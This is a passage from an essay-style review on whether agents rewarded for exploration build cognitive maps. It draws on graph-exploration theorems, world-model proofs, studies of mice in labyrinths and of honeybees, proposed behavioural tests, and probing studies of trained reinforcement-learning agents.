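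A map takes far more memory than the name of a single room. In a building with 1,000 rooms and three doors per room, a name takes 10 bits, while a list of the 1,500 connections, with two names each, takes 30,000 bits. Reingold's method needs some constant multiple of 10 bits, although the constant may be large and the walk very long.

Budach's theorem concerns machines that always do the same thing in the same situation, whereas most trained policies sample their actions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that these policies will eventually need a growing memory. Even with no memory, an agent that picks exits at random will eventually visit every place in a finite building with two-way passages. A typical navigation network also has thousands of numbers in its hidden state, which can easily hold log n bits for any real building. The practical question is therefore how quickly an agent can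 explore with little memory.

### A maze without loops

Consider a maze that starts at one place and splits in two at every junction, six times over. It has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 places and 126 passages, and mathematicians call it a binary tree. (Researchers have also tested mice and predictive agents in mazes of this kind.)

An agent can explore the maze with a single rule: always leave by the next exit after the one you entered by, going back to exit 1 after the last. If it enters a junction with three exits by exit 1, it leaves by exit 2, explores everything beyond, and comes back through exit 2. It then does the same with exit 3 and leaves by exit 1. At a dead end, the only exit is the one it entered by, so it turns round. It crosses each of the 126 passages once in each direction and is back at the start after 252 moves.

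Bojko, Gotfryd and colleagues (2021), in *Tree exploration in dual-memory model*, call this the basic walk and note that it needs no memory if the agent can sense which exit it came in through. If the agent's camera faces the way it is moving, that exit is the opening behind it. When the exits are numbered in order around each junction, following the rule is the same as keeping one hand on the wall. Czyzowicz, Dobrev and colleagues (2009), in *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs*, prove that any deterministic agent without memory that can explore all trees follows this rule, though it may number the exits differently.

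A complete map would not make the agent any faster. To visit all 127 places, an agent must cross every passage twice, except the six between the start and its last dead end. This takes at least 252 − 6 = 246 moves, and the next-exit rule reaches its last dead end on move 246.

An agent that picks exits at random does much worse. In a tree with m passages, it needs 2m moves on average to get from one end of a passage to the other and back. Adding this up for all 126 passages gives an upper limit on its average time to visit everything:

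2 × 126 × 126 = 31,752 moves

The true average is lower, because the sum assumes that the agent must visit the places in a fixed order. Even so, an agent that finishes in 246 moves would look impressive compared with a random one, and an observer could easily conclude that it has a map.

An agent exploring a tree needs memory if it has to know when it has finished. *Tree Exploration with Little Memory*, by Diks, Fraigniaud and colleagues, shows that no fixed amount of memory lets a robot explore all trees and then stop, even if it knows which exit it came in by and no place has more than a few exits. If it has to stop where it started, it needs on the order of log n bits in a tree with n nodes. Exploration rewards seldom create this need, because training episodes usually end after a set number of steps and the agent loses nothing by continuing to move.

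### Loops and open rooms

The next-exit rule relies on there being no loops. A ring-shaped corridor with eight junctions, each with one cupboard on the outer side and one on the inner side, has 24 places and 24 passages. An agent that keeps its right hand on the outer wall enters each outer cupboard, comes out and carries on round the ring. After 24 moves it is back where it started and has visited 16 of the 24 places. It then repeats this circuit forever and never enters an inner cupboard. The rule works in a tree because one continuous wall runs past every place, but the ring's inner and outer walls do not connect.

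A designer who knew this building could fix the rule by adding one more bit of memory, so that the agent tried the second cupboard before leaving each junction. Budach's theorem implies that the new version would fail in some other maze, and that every later version would also fail in some maze, as long as the agent acts deterministically and its memory stays fixed in size.

Being able to recognize a place makes a great difference to exploration. Disser and colleagues recount that a machine with finite memory can explore any maze on a square grid if it has two pebbles that it can drop and pick up again, but not if it has only one. In *Zero-Memory Graph Exploration with Unknown Inports*, Böckenhauer, Frei and colleagues (2023) studied how loops make exploration harder. Their agent has no memory and cannot sense which exit it came in by, but it can paint each place once and see the colours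 of neighbouring places. It must visit every place, return to the start and stop. Three colours are enough for any tree (a layout without loops), whereas some layouts with n places require n − 1. The number of colours needed depends on the length of the longest loop. For layouts with 24 places and a longest loop of eight, like the ring corridor, the agent needs at least 13 colours, and 15 are always enough.

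These painted marks record visited places outside the agent. An agent that can tell places apart can keep the record in memory instead. *Graph Exploration* (Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel, 2024) describes the standard method for labelled places, depth-first search. The agent takes an untried exit whenever it can and backs up when it reaches a place it already knows. This crosses all m passages within 2m moves, or 48 in the ring corridor. The fastest known method needs m moves plus a number proportional to n, the number of places, which saves many moves only when there are many more passages than places. A camera agent falls between the labelled and unlabelled cases, since some rooms look distinctive and some corridors do not.

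Depth-first search needs a record of visited places, the exits already tried and the way back. A topological map becomes useful when there is a shorter route than the way back. Suppose that rooms 1 to 20 form a loop, and the agent has just gone all the way round and returned to room 1. It remembers an untried door in room 5, which is 16 moves away if it retraces its steps but only four if it carries on past room 1. In an episode of fixed length, the agent could use the 12 moves it saves to reach new rooms.

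Regular open rooms are easier to explore than loops of corridor. *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (Amir, Rabinovich and Bruckstein, 2024) models an empty rectangular room as a grid of cells. The agent is deterministic, has a compass and sees only the neighbouring cells. With no memory, it cannot patrol a room of ten by ten cells, because all the cells away from the walls look alike and it would make the same move in each. With one bit of memory, it can patrol an empty rectangular room of any size. Furniture makes the room less regular, and once it forms a maze, Budach's theorem applies again.

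An exploration reward therefore gives an agent more reason to form a map in some buildings than in others. A map adds nothing to coverage when the rooms are connected as a tree and the agent can see which exit it used to enter each room. It can save many moves in a building with many loops and few distinctive rooms, especially when the episode is too short for a simpler strategy to finish.

### What competence at many goals implies

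A different line of theory starts from what an agent can do and asks what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains a model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent's success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate for every goal with up to n sub-goals. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

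√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Imagine a sticky door that opens on 80 per cent of pushes. If the agent steps left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in a series of pushes. If it steps right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent's first step shows which outcome is more likely. By varying k, the experimenter finds the point at which the agent switches sides, and uses it to estimate the probability that the door opens on a given push. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

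In a building where nothing is random, every P is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, so the policy determines where each move leads from each place. That is a topological map, so the theorem does establish that this kind of agent contains the information. Richens and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the true state, that it acts deterministically, and that the environment's rules do not change. It doesn't distinguish between a layout stored in the weights during training and one that the agent works out on a first visit.

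An agent trained on a single exploration reward need not meet the theorem's main condition. It takes no goals, so we can't offer it bets and can observe only one behaviour, from which we may learn little. The next-exit rule, for example, is the same in every tree, so nobody could work out from the rule alone which tree the agent is in. An agent that was also given ordinary goals might still not need a map. By following the rule, it would get to every place in the 127-place maze within 252 moves, so it would achieve any goal of the form "eventually reach this place" without knowing where the place is. It would fail if the goals had a time limit, or if it were offered the either-or bets used in the proof.

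Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the full state. The extension is weaker evidence for maps than it sounds. In its proof, an agent can make the right first choice and then achieve the best possible result by moving at random, because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, and an agent with goals about its own observations could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

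*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that if an agent does well on average at betting on what it will observe after given actions, its memory must distinguish any two histories that call for clearly different bets. Its memory then works somewhat like a belief about the hidden state. But the result covers only the distinctions that the bets test. The first-visit reward tests only whether an agent distinguishes histories that call for different next moves towards new places. If the same turn is best in two buildings, an exploring agent can treat them as the same building at that moment without losing any reward.

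Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that an agent may be in either of two environments, that it must pass through the same state in both, and that the good actions there have nothing in common. Its memory on arrival must then differ between the two environments by at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ργᵗg)

The difference ranges from 0, when the distributions of memory contents are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. In each environment, ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible value, ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state at step t, γ is the discount factor, and g is how much better the good actions are than the others. If ε = 0.09, ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.9 and g = 1 in both environments, each η is 0.1 and the difference is at least 0.8.

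This requires the agent to remember something that separates the two environments, which could be a single bit. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model of how actions change the state can be decoded from memory only if the memory also suffices to predict the value of many additional goals, each testing a one-step consequence of an action. Their goals assign a value to each change of state, so a first-visit reward fits only if the record of visited places counts as part of the state. The theorem would then assume much of what an exploring network has to remember.

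### What training finds

These results describe optimal or near-optimal agents, and training may produce neither. Mutti and colleagues obtained their best memory-based policies by solving three-place problems exactly, whereas training has to find a network's policy through many small changes to its weights. Simple habits can earn a good deal of reward early on. For instance, the agents that Savinov and colleagues trained explored new mazes fairly well without memory.

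The loop of 20 rooms shows why a network might stop there. If it takes ten steps to cross a room, the untried door in room 5 is 40 steps away by the short route and 160 by the long one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward behind that door is worth 0.67 by the short route and 0.20 by the long one. Training can therefore favour the short route, but only once the agent has happened to take it. Training must also link the higher discounted reward to something the network stored when the agent passed through room 5, about 160 steps earlier. Until then, a network that keeps the agent moving without taking the door into account may do nearly as well.

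A network trained in many kinds of building may also learn to record how rooms connect because this helps in some of them. It may keep doing so in a maze without loops, where optimal exploration doesn't require it. A wall-following network and one with a full map could both finish the 127-place maze in 246 moves, so perfect coverage there would not show which of the two training had produced.

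## Which behaviour separates a map from reaction or simple memory?

Biologists have watched real mice explore a maze with the same layout as the 127-place tree. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected each mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth with 63 T-shaped junctions and 64 dead ends, then left the animal alone for seven hours. Ten thirsty mice could find water at one dead end. Ten others had food and water in the cage. One of these ten barely entered the maze, but the other nine still spent an average of 44 per cent of their time there.

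The researchers scored each mouse's exploration with a simple ratio:

E = 32/N₃₂

The score is 32/N₃₂, where N₃₂ is the number of visits to dead ends, including repeats, that a mouse makes before it has seen 32 different ones. An agent that never repeats a dead end scores 1, and one that picks exits at random scores 0.23. The mice averaged 0.39, whether or not there was water to find. Someone could easily attribute their advantage over random choice to a map.

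Most of the gap between the mice and the random walker comes from habits at junctions. The stem of each T leads towards the entrance, and its two arms lead deeper into the maze. The mice usually carried on through a junction instead of turning back, whichever way they entered it. After a left turn they tended to turn right, and after a right turn, left. When they arrived from an arm, they slightly preferred the stem to the opposite arm. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a walker with these habits, expressed as four probabilities, and a memory of only its last action. It reached about 87 per cent of the mice's efficiency, compared with 60 per cent for the random walker. Memory of visited places may account for some of the rest, but a model that used longer histories, about four locations on average, came no closer. The mice's score of 0.39 is also not high, since an agent with no memory can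 score 1 in a tree by taking the exits in a fixed order.

After about ten drinks, the thirsty mice could often go straight from the entrance to the water, which takes six correct three-way choices in a row. In at least five of the ten mice, direct runs to the water from distant parts of the maze later became more frequent quite suddenly. One mouse made these runs at the same rate as similar runs to comparable dead ends until 2,070 seconds into its time in the maze, when the rate of runs to the water rose fivefold. The turning habits don't lead to any particular dead end, so the runs to the water required some knowledge of the layout, but the mice didn't show that knowledge in how they explored.

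### Letting movement do the work of memory

A robot can also appear to know more than it does. *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) shows that agents with no internal state can solve fairly complex tasks by coordinating perception with action. Nolfi points out that such an agent can seek out informative views and avoid ambiguous ones, because its movements partly determine what its sensors receive.

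In the hall between the kitchen and the bedroom, a view of both doors doesn't show which room the agent came from, so a reactive policy can't use it to choose the right door. But suppose the agent always turns left as it leaves a room, and this happens to leave it facing the next door. It then enters the bedroom without ever seeing both doors at once. Its heading, rather than its network, stores the information that it came from the kitchen.

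Nolfi also describes cases between purely reactive agents and agents with full internal representations. An agent may record only its own past actions, but this record can indirectly carry information about its surroundings. For instance, if an agent always walks straight until it hits a wall, its step count can indicate the size of the room.

### The dispute over honeybees

Researchers have argued for decades about whether insects have cognitive maps. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) places this dispute within twentieth-century research on animal behaviour. Much of the argument is about whether a simpler mechanism could produce the flights attributed to a map.

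Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built such a mechanism as an artificial neural network. It has a path integrator, a stored vector (a distance and direction from the nest) for each of two food sources, and separate memories of landmarks. Each route landmark is linked only to a compass direction in which to walk. The network can't combine these memories into an overall layout, yet the simulated insect takes shortcuts. If it finds food source A empty, it can switch to the stored vector for B and subtract its current position:

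d = B − c

If A is 100 metres north of the nest and B is 100 metres east, then c = (0, 100), B = (100, 0) and d = (100, −100). The insect walks 141 metres southeast, along a line it has never travelled.

The network also reproduced the behaviour of bees that experimenters had caught at a feeder and released somewhere else. The simulated bee first flew in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searched until it came across a familiar landmark, which guided it towards the hive.

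*Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues, 2014) describes a test designed to rule out this mechanism. Bees get compass directions from the sun, using an internal clock to correct for its movement. The researchers shifted that clock by keeping bees under general anaesthetic for six hours. If the bees relied on compass directions linked to landmarks, they should have flown the wrong way both at first and after they noticed their mistake. If they used a map of the terrain, only their initial direction should have been wrong.

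In the first experiment, the initial flights of the shifted bees differed from those of the control bees by about 62 degrees. Still, 19 of the 24 shifted bees and 11 of the 13 controls got home, and the researchers found no evidence that the shifted bees took longer after the initial flight. This is good evidence that bees don't rely only on sun-based directions to get home, but the title's "proves" is a stronger claim.

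Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, replied that the bees could have steered by sight. An insect can compare the current view with a remembered one and turn until the two match best, without a compass or a map. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at two release points and found that the direction in which it best matched the view from the feeder towards the hive was close to the true direction of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic had erased the path-integration vector.

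Their reconstruction covers the release points of the second experiment, where a line of bushes was in view. In the first experiment, the skyline rose no more than 2 degrees, about the limit of what a bee can resolve, which leaves the pattern of the ground as the remaining cue. Cheeseman and colleagues think the bees used this pattern to locate themselves on a map, while Cheung and colleagues think it was part of the view that the bees matched, and the bees' return home is consistent with both explanations.

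One observation is harder to explain without a map. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes displaced bees that flew several hundred metres straight to a feeder they could not see, then went on to the hive. *The internal maps of insects*, a review that tries to explain insect navigation with only path integration, stored vectors and remembered views, notes that these bees had no reason to have learned a visual route to the feeder from there. Cruse and Wehner suggested that the bees' flight was a compromise between a landmark's homeward direction and the stored vector to the feeder. The review objects that this requires homeward and outward memories to be active at once. However, it also notes that bees caught as they left the hive have not taken such shortcuts to the feeder.

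The dispute has continued. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, proposes that bees remember aerial pictures that form a network of geographically defined places. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can store several path-integration vectors and recall them at a familiar location. They think a map made of vectors requires both abilities, and they defended the need for such memories in *Reply to Zhang et al* (2025).

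### Seven tests and what they predict

Simulations avoid some difficulties of working with bees. An experimenter can make two rooms identical in every pixel, move an agent without the agent detecting it, and erase its memory between trials. The table gives the predictions for seven tests.

| Test | Reactive policy | Short history | Path integration | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut memory to the last k steps | No change | No change until k is very small | Loses its position relative to the start | Loses what it saw more than k steps ago |
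| Junctions that look identical | Same choice probabilities at each | Different choices only if the last few steps differed | Different choices, until errors build up | Different choices |
| Shortcut across open floor | Only to a visible goal | Only to a goal seen moments ago | Yes | Yes, if the map is metric |
| Blocked route | Turns round and wanders | Turns round and tries the next opening | Keeps heading towards the goal | Takes the best remaining route |
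| Return to the start | By luck or wall-following | Only from a few steps away | In a straight line, even into walls | By the shortest open route |
| Release from a new starting point | Acts on what it sees | Does the same after a few steps | Misses by the distance of the move | Corrects itself once it recognizes a place |
| New goal after exploring | Searches afresh | Searches afresh | Heads straight there if it stored the position | Takes an efficient route at once |

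Limiting an agent's memory to its most recent steps shows how far back the useful information goes, but not what form it takes. If coverage stops improving beyond five steps of memory, a map of the whole building can't be producing that coverage. If it keeps improving up to 500 steps, the agent may be using a map, a list of visited places or a running total of its movements. A memory cut can also hurt performance simply by putting the network in a state that never occurred in training. Training a new network for each memory length avoids this problem, but shows what a network can do with each length rather than what the original network did. Researchers have tried memory cuts on curious agents and blind ones.

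When junctions look identical, it is hard to rule out other cues to the agent's location. An agent may arrive at a slightly different angle each time, as in the hall, or it may count junctions and turn left at the third. The experimenter should therefore fix the angle of arrival and vary the number of junctions. Rosenberg and colleagues could not make their corridors identical, so after four mice had learned the way to the water, they rotated the maze by 180 degrees so that any scent trail or flaw in the walls would lead to the dead end opposite. Three of the mice went to the water without visiting that dead end first, and the fourth went there once before finding the water.

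A shortcut across open floor is weak evidence of a map, since the network that Cruse and Wehner built takes shortcuts without a usable one. Blind navigation agents also take shortcuts. An insect that stores vectors from a single nest represents several places in one coordinate system, but according to *The internal maps of insects*, the main question is whether it can use that information to plan.

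Blocking a route can show whether an agent is planning. Suppose an agent can reach the kitchen through the hall or the living room, and the hall door is then shut. An agent that knows only the direction of the kitchen keeps running into the wall between them, while one with a topological map goes through the living room. Only the first attempt after the change is informative, because the agent may learn the detour by trial and error after that. It also helps to choose a layout in which the direction of the goal is misleading. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* used a maze optimized to distinguish navigation by direction from navigation by the maze's structure. The mice took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience of the maze.

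An animal can return directly to the start of a labyrinth without a map if a simple turning rule leads there. On their first trip into the maze, the mice that Rosenberg and colleagues studied usually came home directly from a dead end, often by a different route from the one they had taken in. A random walker would make the six correct choices only once in 3⁶ = 729 attempts. Path integration can't be the whole explanation, because following the straight-line direction home would have left a mouse stuck in another dead end from all 13 places where these first runs began. But the mice could have used a turning rule instead of a map. The stem of every junction leads towards the entrance, so a mouse that always turned into the stem would get home from any dead end.

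To test release from a new starting point, an experimenter can move a simulated agent five metres east without changing its hidden state. A pure path integrator will then end up five metres east of its goal. An agent that corrects its course is using something it sees, but it may be matching remembered views, as the bees may have been. For stronger evidence, according to *The internal maps of insects*, the animal would have to set off from a familiar place in a direction that fits a recalled position but that it could not have got from any remembered view.

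Reusing what was learned during earlier exploration is a form of Tolman's latent learning. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice learn the shortest route to a shelter while exploring freely, before any threat appears. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) used computer models to analyse how mice learned a reconfigurable labyrinth. The analysis suggests that the mice did much of their learning before the first reward, as they built a model of the maze. Mutant mice without a hippocampus or neocortex could still learn such routes, but they explored less efficiently and so learned later. This is another reason not to define a map by the brain structure that holds it.

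The same test is awkward for an agent trained only to explore, because it has no input for a goal. Researchers can train a new output layer that sends the agent to places it has passed, but the extra training might create the ability they are looking for. A more suitable test would use the agent's existing tendency to seek new places.

### Three sides of a square

A hypothetical experiment uses a building of identical-looking square rooms, with a closed door in the middle of each wall. The experimenter unlocks one door at a time, leading the agent one room north, one room east and one room south. The agent is now in the room next to the one where it started. The experimenter then unlocks two doors the agent has never opened. The west door leads back to the starting room, and the east door leads to a new one. In half the trials the walk is a mirror image (north, west, south), so that a fixed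 preference for left or right cancels out.

Suppose the agent chooses the new room in 80 of 100 trials. If each choice were a coin toss, the average would be 50 and the standard deviation √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 80 is six standard deviations above the average. The exact probability of 80 or more is

P = [C(100, 80) + C(100, 81) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(100, n) is the number of ways to pick n trials out of 100. That is about one chance in 1.8 billion.

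The calculation assumes independent trials. If the policy always does the same thing in the same situation, running it 100 times in the same simulated building amounts to one trial. The experimenter therefore has to change how the building looks from trial to trial, while keeping all its rooms alike within each trial, and reset the agent's hidden state each time.

Such a result would rule out a reactive policy, which receives the same input in both versions of the walk and so can't average more than 50. It would also rule out a list of remembered views, because the new room and the old one look the same. It would rule out a purely topological map too, because the agent has never gone through the west door and so has no record of a connection there. The agent needs distances and directions to infer one.

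Simpler explanations remain possible. The agent has just made two right turns, and the new room is on its left, so a policy that strictly followed the mice's habit of alternating turns would choose the new room every time. So would a path integrator that tends to move away from the start.

Two longer walks can separate these possibilities. In the first, the agent goes ten rooms north, one east and ten south, ending next door to its starting room again. In the second, it goes nine north, one east and ten south, so neither the east nor the west door leads to a room it has visited. The last 20 moves are the same in both walks. A policy that relies on those moves, or on alternating turns, should therefore favour the east door equally in both, while an agent that records which positions it has visited should favour it only in the first.

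Another walk tests whether the agent merely tends to move away from the start. The agent goes three rooms west, two north, one east and one south. The west door now leads to a room it has visited, and the east door leads to a new room that is closer to the start. An agent that merely moves away from the start would wrongly choose the west door.

An agent that passed all these versions would have to keep track of its position over at least 20 moves and remember where it had been. This requires path integration and a list of visited coordinates, but not a map. To test whether the agent also knows how the rooms connect, the experimenter could leave the only untried door several rooms away, with a short route and a long route to it.

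Failure would be harder to interpret, because late in training an agent that received a lifelong count bonus has almost no reason to prefer the new room, even if it knows which room is new.

### Studying trained agents like foraging animals

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) applied methods from animal research to agents with a general-purpose recurrent memory. The simulated world, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96-cell grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep when tired. Food in a patch runs out for a time, so the agent has to leave and come back later.

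These agents received no exploration reward. At each step the program checked four quantities on the agent's behalf:

r = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The agent gets 0.5 when all four are above half of their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one below it. Exploration raises the reward only because it leads to food and water. The main agents also had an extra output trained to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point, with a penalty on the squared error. This matters a great deal here because it pushed the network to work out the agent's position, which the policy never received as an input.

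Each agent had 512 recurrent units and trained for three billion steps. Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near the start. After about 20,000 rounds of updates, they abruptly began to travel much further. In an unfamiliar arena, a trained agent first walked in widening loops around its starting point, like a lost ant searching for its nest. Later it returned to food patches by direct routes, and by the end of the episode most successful agents had covered most of the arena. Agents without recurrent memory often got trapped in small loops and died sooner, so a purely reactive policy can't account for the results.

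To find out what guided the return visits, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices between patches. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and to a lesser extent avoided patches where they had met predators. This suggests they remembered something about particular places. But the evidence is limited because the model doesn't include the distance to each patch, and an agent that simply stayed in the same area would also tend to return to patches it had visited recently.

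The researchers then trained linear decoders on the hidden state to recover the agent's position relative to the start. The decoders did better than chance for times up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as a sign of long-range memory and planning. But decoding future positions may not require a plan, since where an agent will be shortly depends a good deal on its current direction of travel.

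The paper concludes that planning-like behaviour can arise without a built-in map or world model. Its experiments do not distinguish a map from path integration with a few stored positions. That simpler mechanism would also produce direct returns to food and the periodic visits to the starting point that the researchers observed. They did not block routes or move agents to new places.

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position-prediction task, linear decoders identified the agents' position no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The researchers infer that the survival reward alone did not lead the network to encode the agent's position. Yet the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. Either these agents kept track of their position in a form that a linear decoder can't read, or much of the behaviour that looked like mapping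 doesn't depend on knowing where the agent is.

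## What has been found in agents rewarded only for exploring?

The ForageWorld agents explored to survive. Few researchers have looked inside agents rewarded only for exploring. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) made the most direct attempt in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. They let agents explore a room, then used questions in English to find out what the agents' memory contained.

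### Questions about a room

The agent moves through a simulated L-shaped room. In each episode, the program fills the room with a random selection from 50 kinds of object, such as chairs, teddies and buses, in ten colours. The agent sees a small colour image from its own viewpoint and acts for 900 steps, or 30 seconds of simulated time. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it visits each object. Each time it has visited them all, every object counts as new again. The agent's memory is an LSTM with two layers of 256 units, which receives the image, the last action and the last reward, but not the agent's position.

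The probe is a second LSTM that starts from a copy of the agent's hidden state, takes a question such as "What shape is the red object?" as input, and outputs a one-word answer. Das and colleagues trained it on the correct answers but blocked the training signal from reaching the agent, so the agent's memory could not adapt to the questions. They scored the probe's answer at the last step of the episode, when the object might have been out of sight for some time.

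The study compared a plain agent, trained on the reward alone, with two agents that also had to predict what they would see. In both of these, a simulation network starts from the agent's hidden state and receives the agent's next actions, but no new images, for up to 16 steps, or about half a second. It therefore has to predict the view after a turn from what the hidden state already contains.

One version uses action-conditional contrastive predictive coding (CPC|A). A classifier D compares the simulated state s with two encoded images. The image z⁺ is what the agent really saw at that later step, and z⁻ comes from elsewhere in the training data. The loss is

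L = −log D(s, z⁺) − log(1 − D(s, z⁻))

where D is the estimated probability that the image is the real one. If D gives 0.9 to the real image and 0.2 to the false one, the loss is about 0.33. Answering 0.5 every time would give 1.39.

The other version, SimCore, has to generate the later image itself. Its loss is in essence

L = −log p(x | s)

where x is the image the agent actually saw, pixel by pixel. A classifier can succeed by using any feature that separates the real image from the false one, while a generator has to get the colours and shapes right.

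The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of question. The "question alone" column comes from an agent that received blank images, so its probe could use only regularities in the questions and answers. For the last column, Das and colleagues removed the block and trained the agent on the questions as well as exploration.

| Question | Question alone | Reward only | Action-conditional CPC | SimCore | Trained on questions too |
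|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What colour is the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Are there equal numbers of two kinds? (two types) | 49 and 70 | 53 and 70 | 50 and 70 | 56 and 73 | 51 and 76 |
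| What is the blue object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Average | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

All the agents that could see learned to explore well and visited every object more than once. But the probe answered questions about shape, colour and neighbouring objects no better with the plain agent's memory than with no memory. Guessing among the ten colours would be right 10 per cent of the time.

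Das and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A more powerful probe raised SimCore's score but didn't help with the plain agent. The LSTM was large enough to hold the facts, since the agent trained on the questions reached 96 per cent for shape. The agents also ranked in the same order in a different simulator, with six objects in a rectangular room and the same training settings. The training signal reached back through only 50 steps, less than two seconds, which makes it hard to learn to keep anything for longer, but SimCore had the same limit and still retained a great deal.

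Counting questions are the exception. The plain agent's memory raised the probe's accuracy from 24 to 34 per cent for one type and from 24 to 38 per cent for the other. A rough sense of how crowded the room is could be enough to improve a guess, and the agent might get this from its last reward, which signals each time it reaches a new object. It is also unclear whether training produced this information, because there was no untrained control and an LSTM with random weights might retain some trace of how cluttered the images were.

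### What the reward gave the agent reason to remember

The plain agent's poor answers are less surprising given what it was rewarded for. A green teddy and a red bus earned it the same reward. It could use which objects it had visited and where the others were to choose its next destination, but it had no use for an object's colour after leaving it. Lampinen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for agents that could not find objects they had passed but never had to reach.

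The agent may not even have needed a record of the objects it had visited. Suppose six objects stand around the room and the agent circles past them in a fixed order. It earns 6 on the first lap. The program then makes all six count as new, so the agent earns another 6 on the second lap without having to know which objects it has visited. Such a circuit may be hard to find in a room with many scattered objects, but steady circling is a good strategy because the rewards refresh.

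The experiment is therefore good evidence that an exploration reward doesn't make a network remember everything it sees. It is much weaker evidence about maps, because none of the questions were about where things were relative to the agent, where the walls ran, or which way led to the other arm of the L. The questions about neighbouring objects come closest, but an agent could learn from one image that a blue chair stands near the table, and that alone wouldn't help it get back to the chair from the far end of the room. SimCore's 59 per cent on these questions shows memory for scenes, which might be part of a map but isn't a map by itself. The experiment also used a single room, with no doors to choose between and no alternative routes, so it can't show whether an agent knows how places connect.

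The questions Das and colleagues asked can miss spatial information in an agent's memory. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct a top-down view of the room from that memory. It made smaller errors with the action-conditional CPC agent than with the plain one, although the two agents did about equally badly on the questions. So the plain agent's memory might also contain information about the layout that its answers don't reveal.

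Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, aimed their probe at the state of the whole environment. Their agent explores two-dimensional worlds that it can see only in part, and its reward is an estimate of how much each new observation improves its predictions:

r = log [p(future observation | history with the latest observation) / p(future observation | history without it)]

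If looking through a door raises the probability the agent assigns to what it will see two steps later from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Watching a noisy TV gives it almost no reward, because static doesn't help it predict later static.

A separate decoder then estimates the true state of the world from the agent's recurrent memory, again without affecting that memory. Azar and colleagues report that their agent learned a better representation than other information-seeking agents, especially when the world contained noise. The memory of this agent, which had an exploration reward, did contain decodable information about its surroundings. But the researchers trained that memory to predict future observations, which is the kind of extra training signal that separated SimCore from the plain agent. The prediction task trained the network to store information from the observations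 that the reward led the agent to seek.

### Exploring with and without a map as input

If a network builds a good map of its own, then supplying one should help it little. Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019), in *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, carried out something close to this comparison in simulated houses, with 20 for training and 20 others for testing. As the agent moves, a program combines its depth images into an occupancy grid. The reward at each step is the area newly added to this grid, minus a penalty for collisions:

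rₜ = α[C(Mₜ₊₁) − C(Mₜ)] − β × (1 if the agent bumped into something, otherwise 0)

C(M) is the area of the grid that the agent knows to be free or blocked, and α and β set the weights. One policy received the colour image together with two views of the grid, a coarse one covering 40 by 40 metres and a detailed one covering 4 by 4. Another received only the colour image. Both had a recurrent layer and learned to imitate 693 routes that people had taken through such houses before being trained on the reward.

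When position estimates were accurate, the policy given the grid covered more ground in unfamiliar houses than the policy given only images. This may be because the image-only network lacked some useful spatial information. But the grid is built from depth images, which the other policy never received, so part of the benefit could come from seeing nearby obstacles more clearly.

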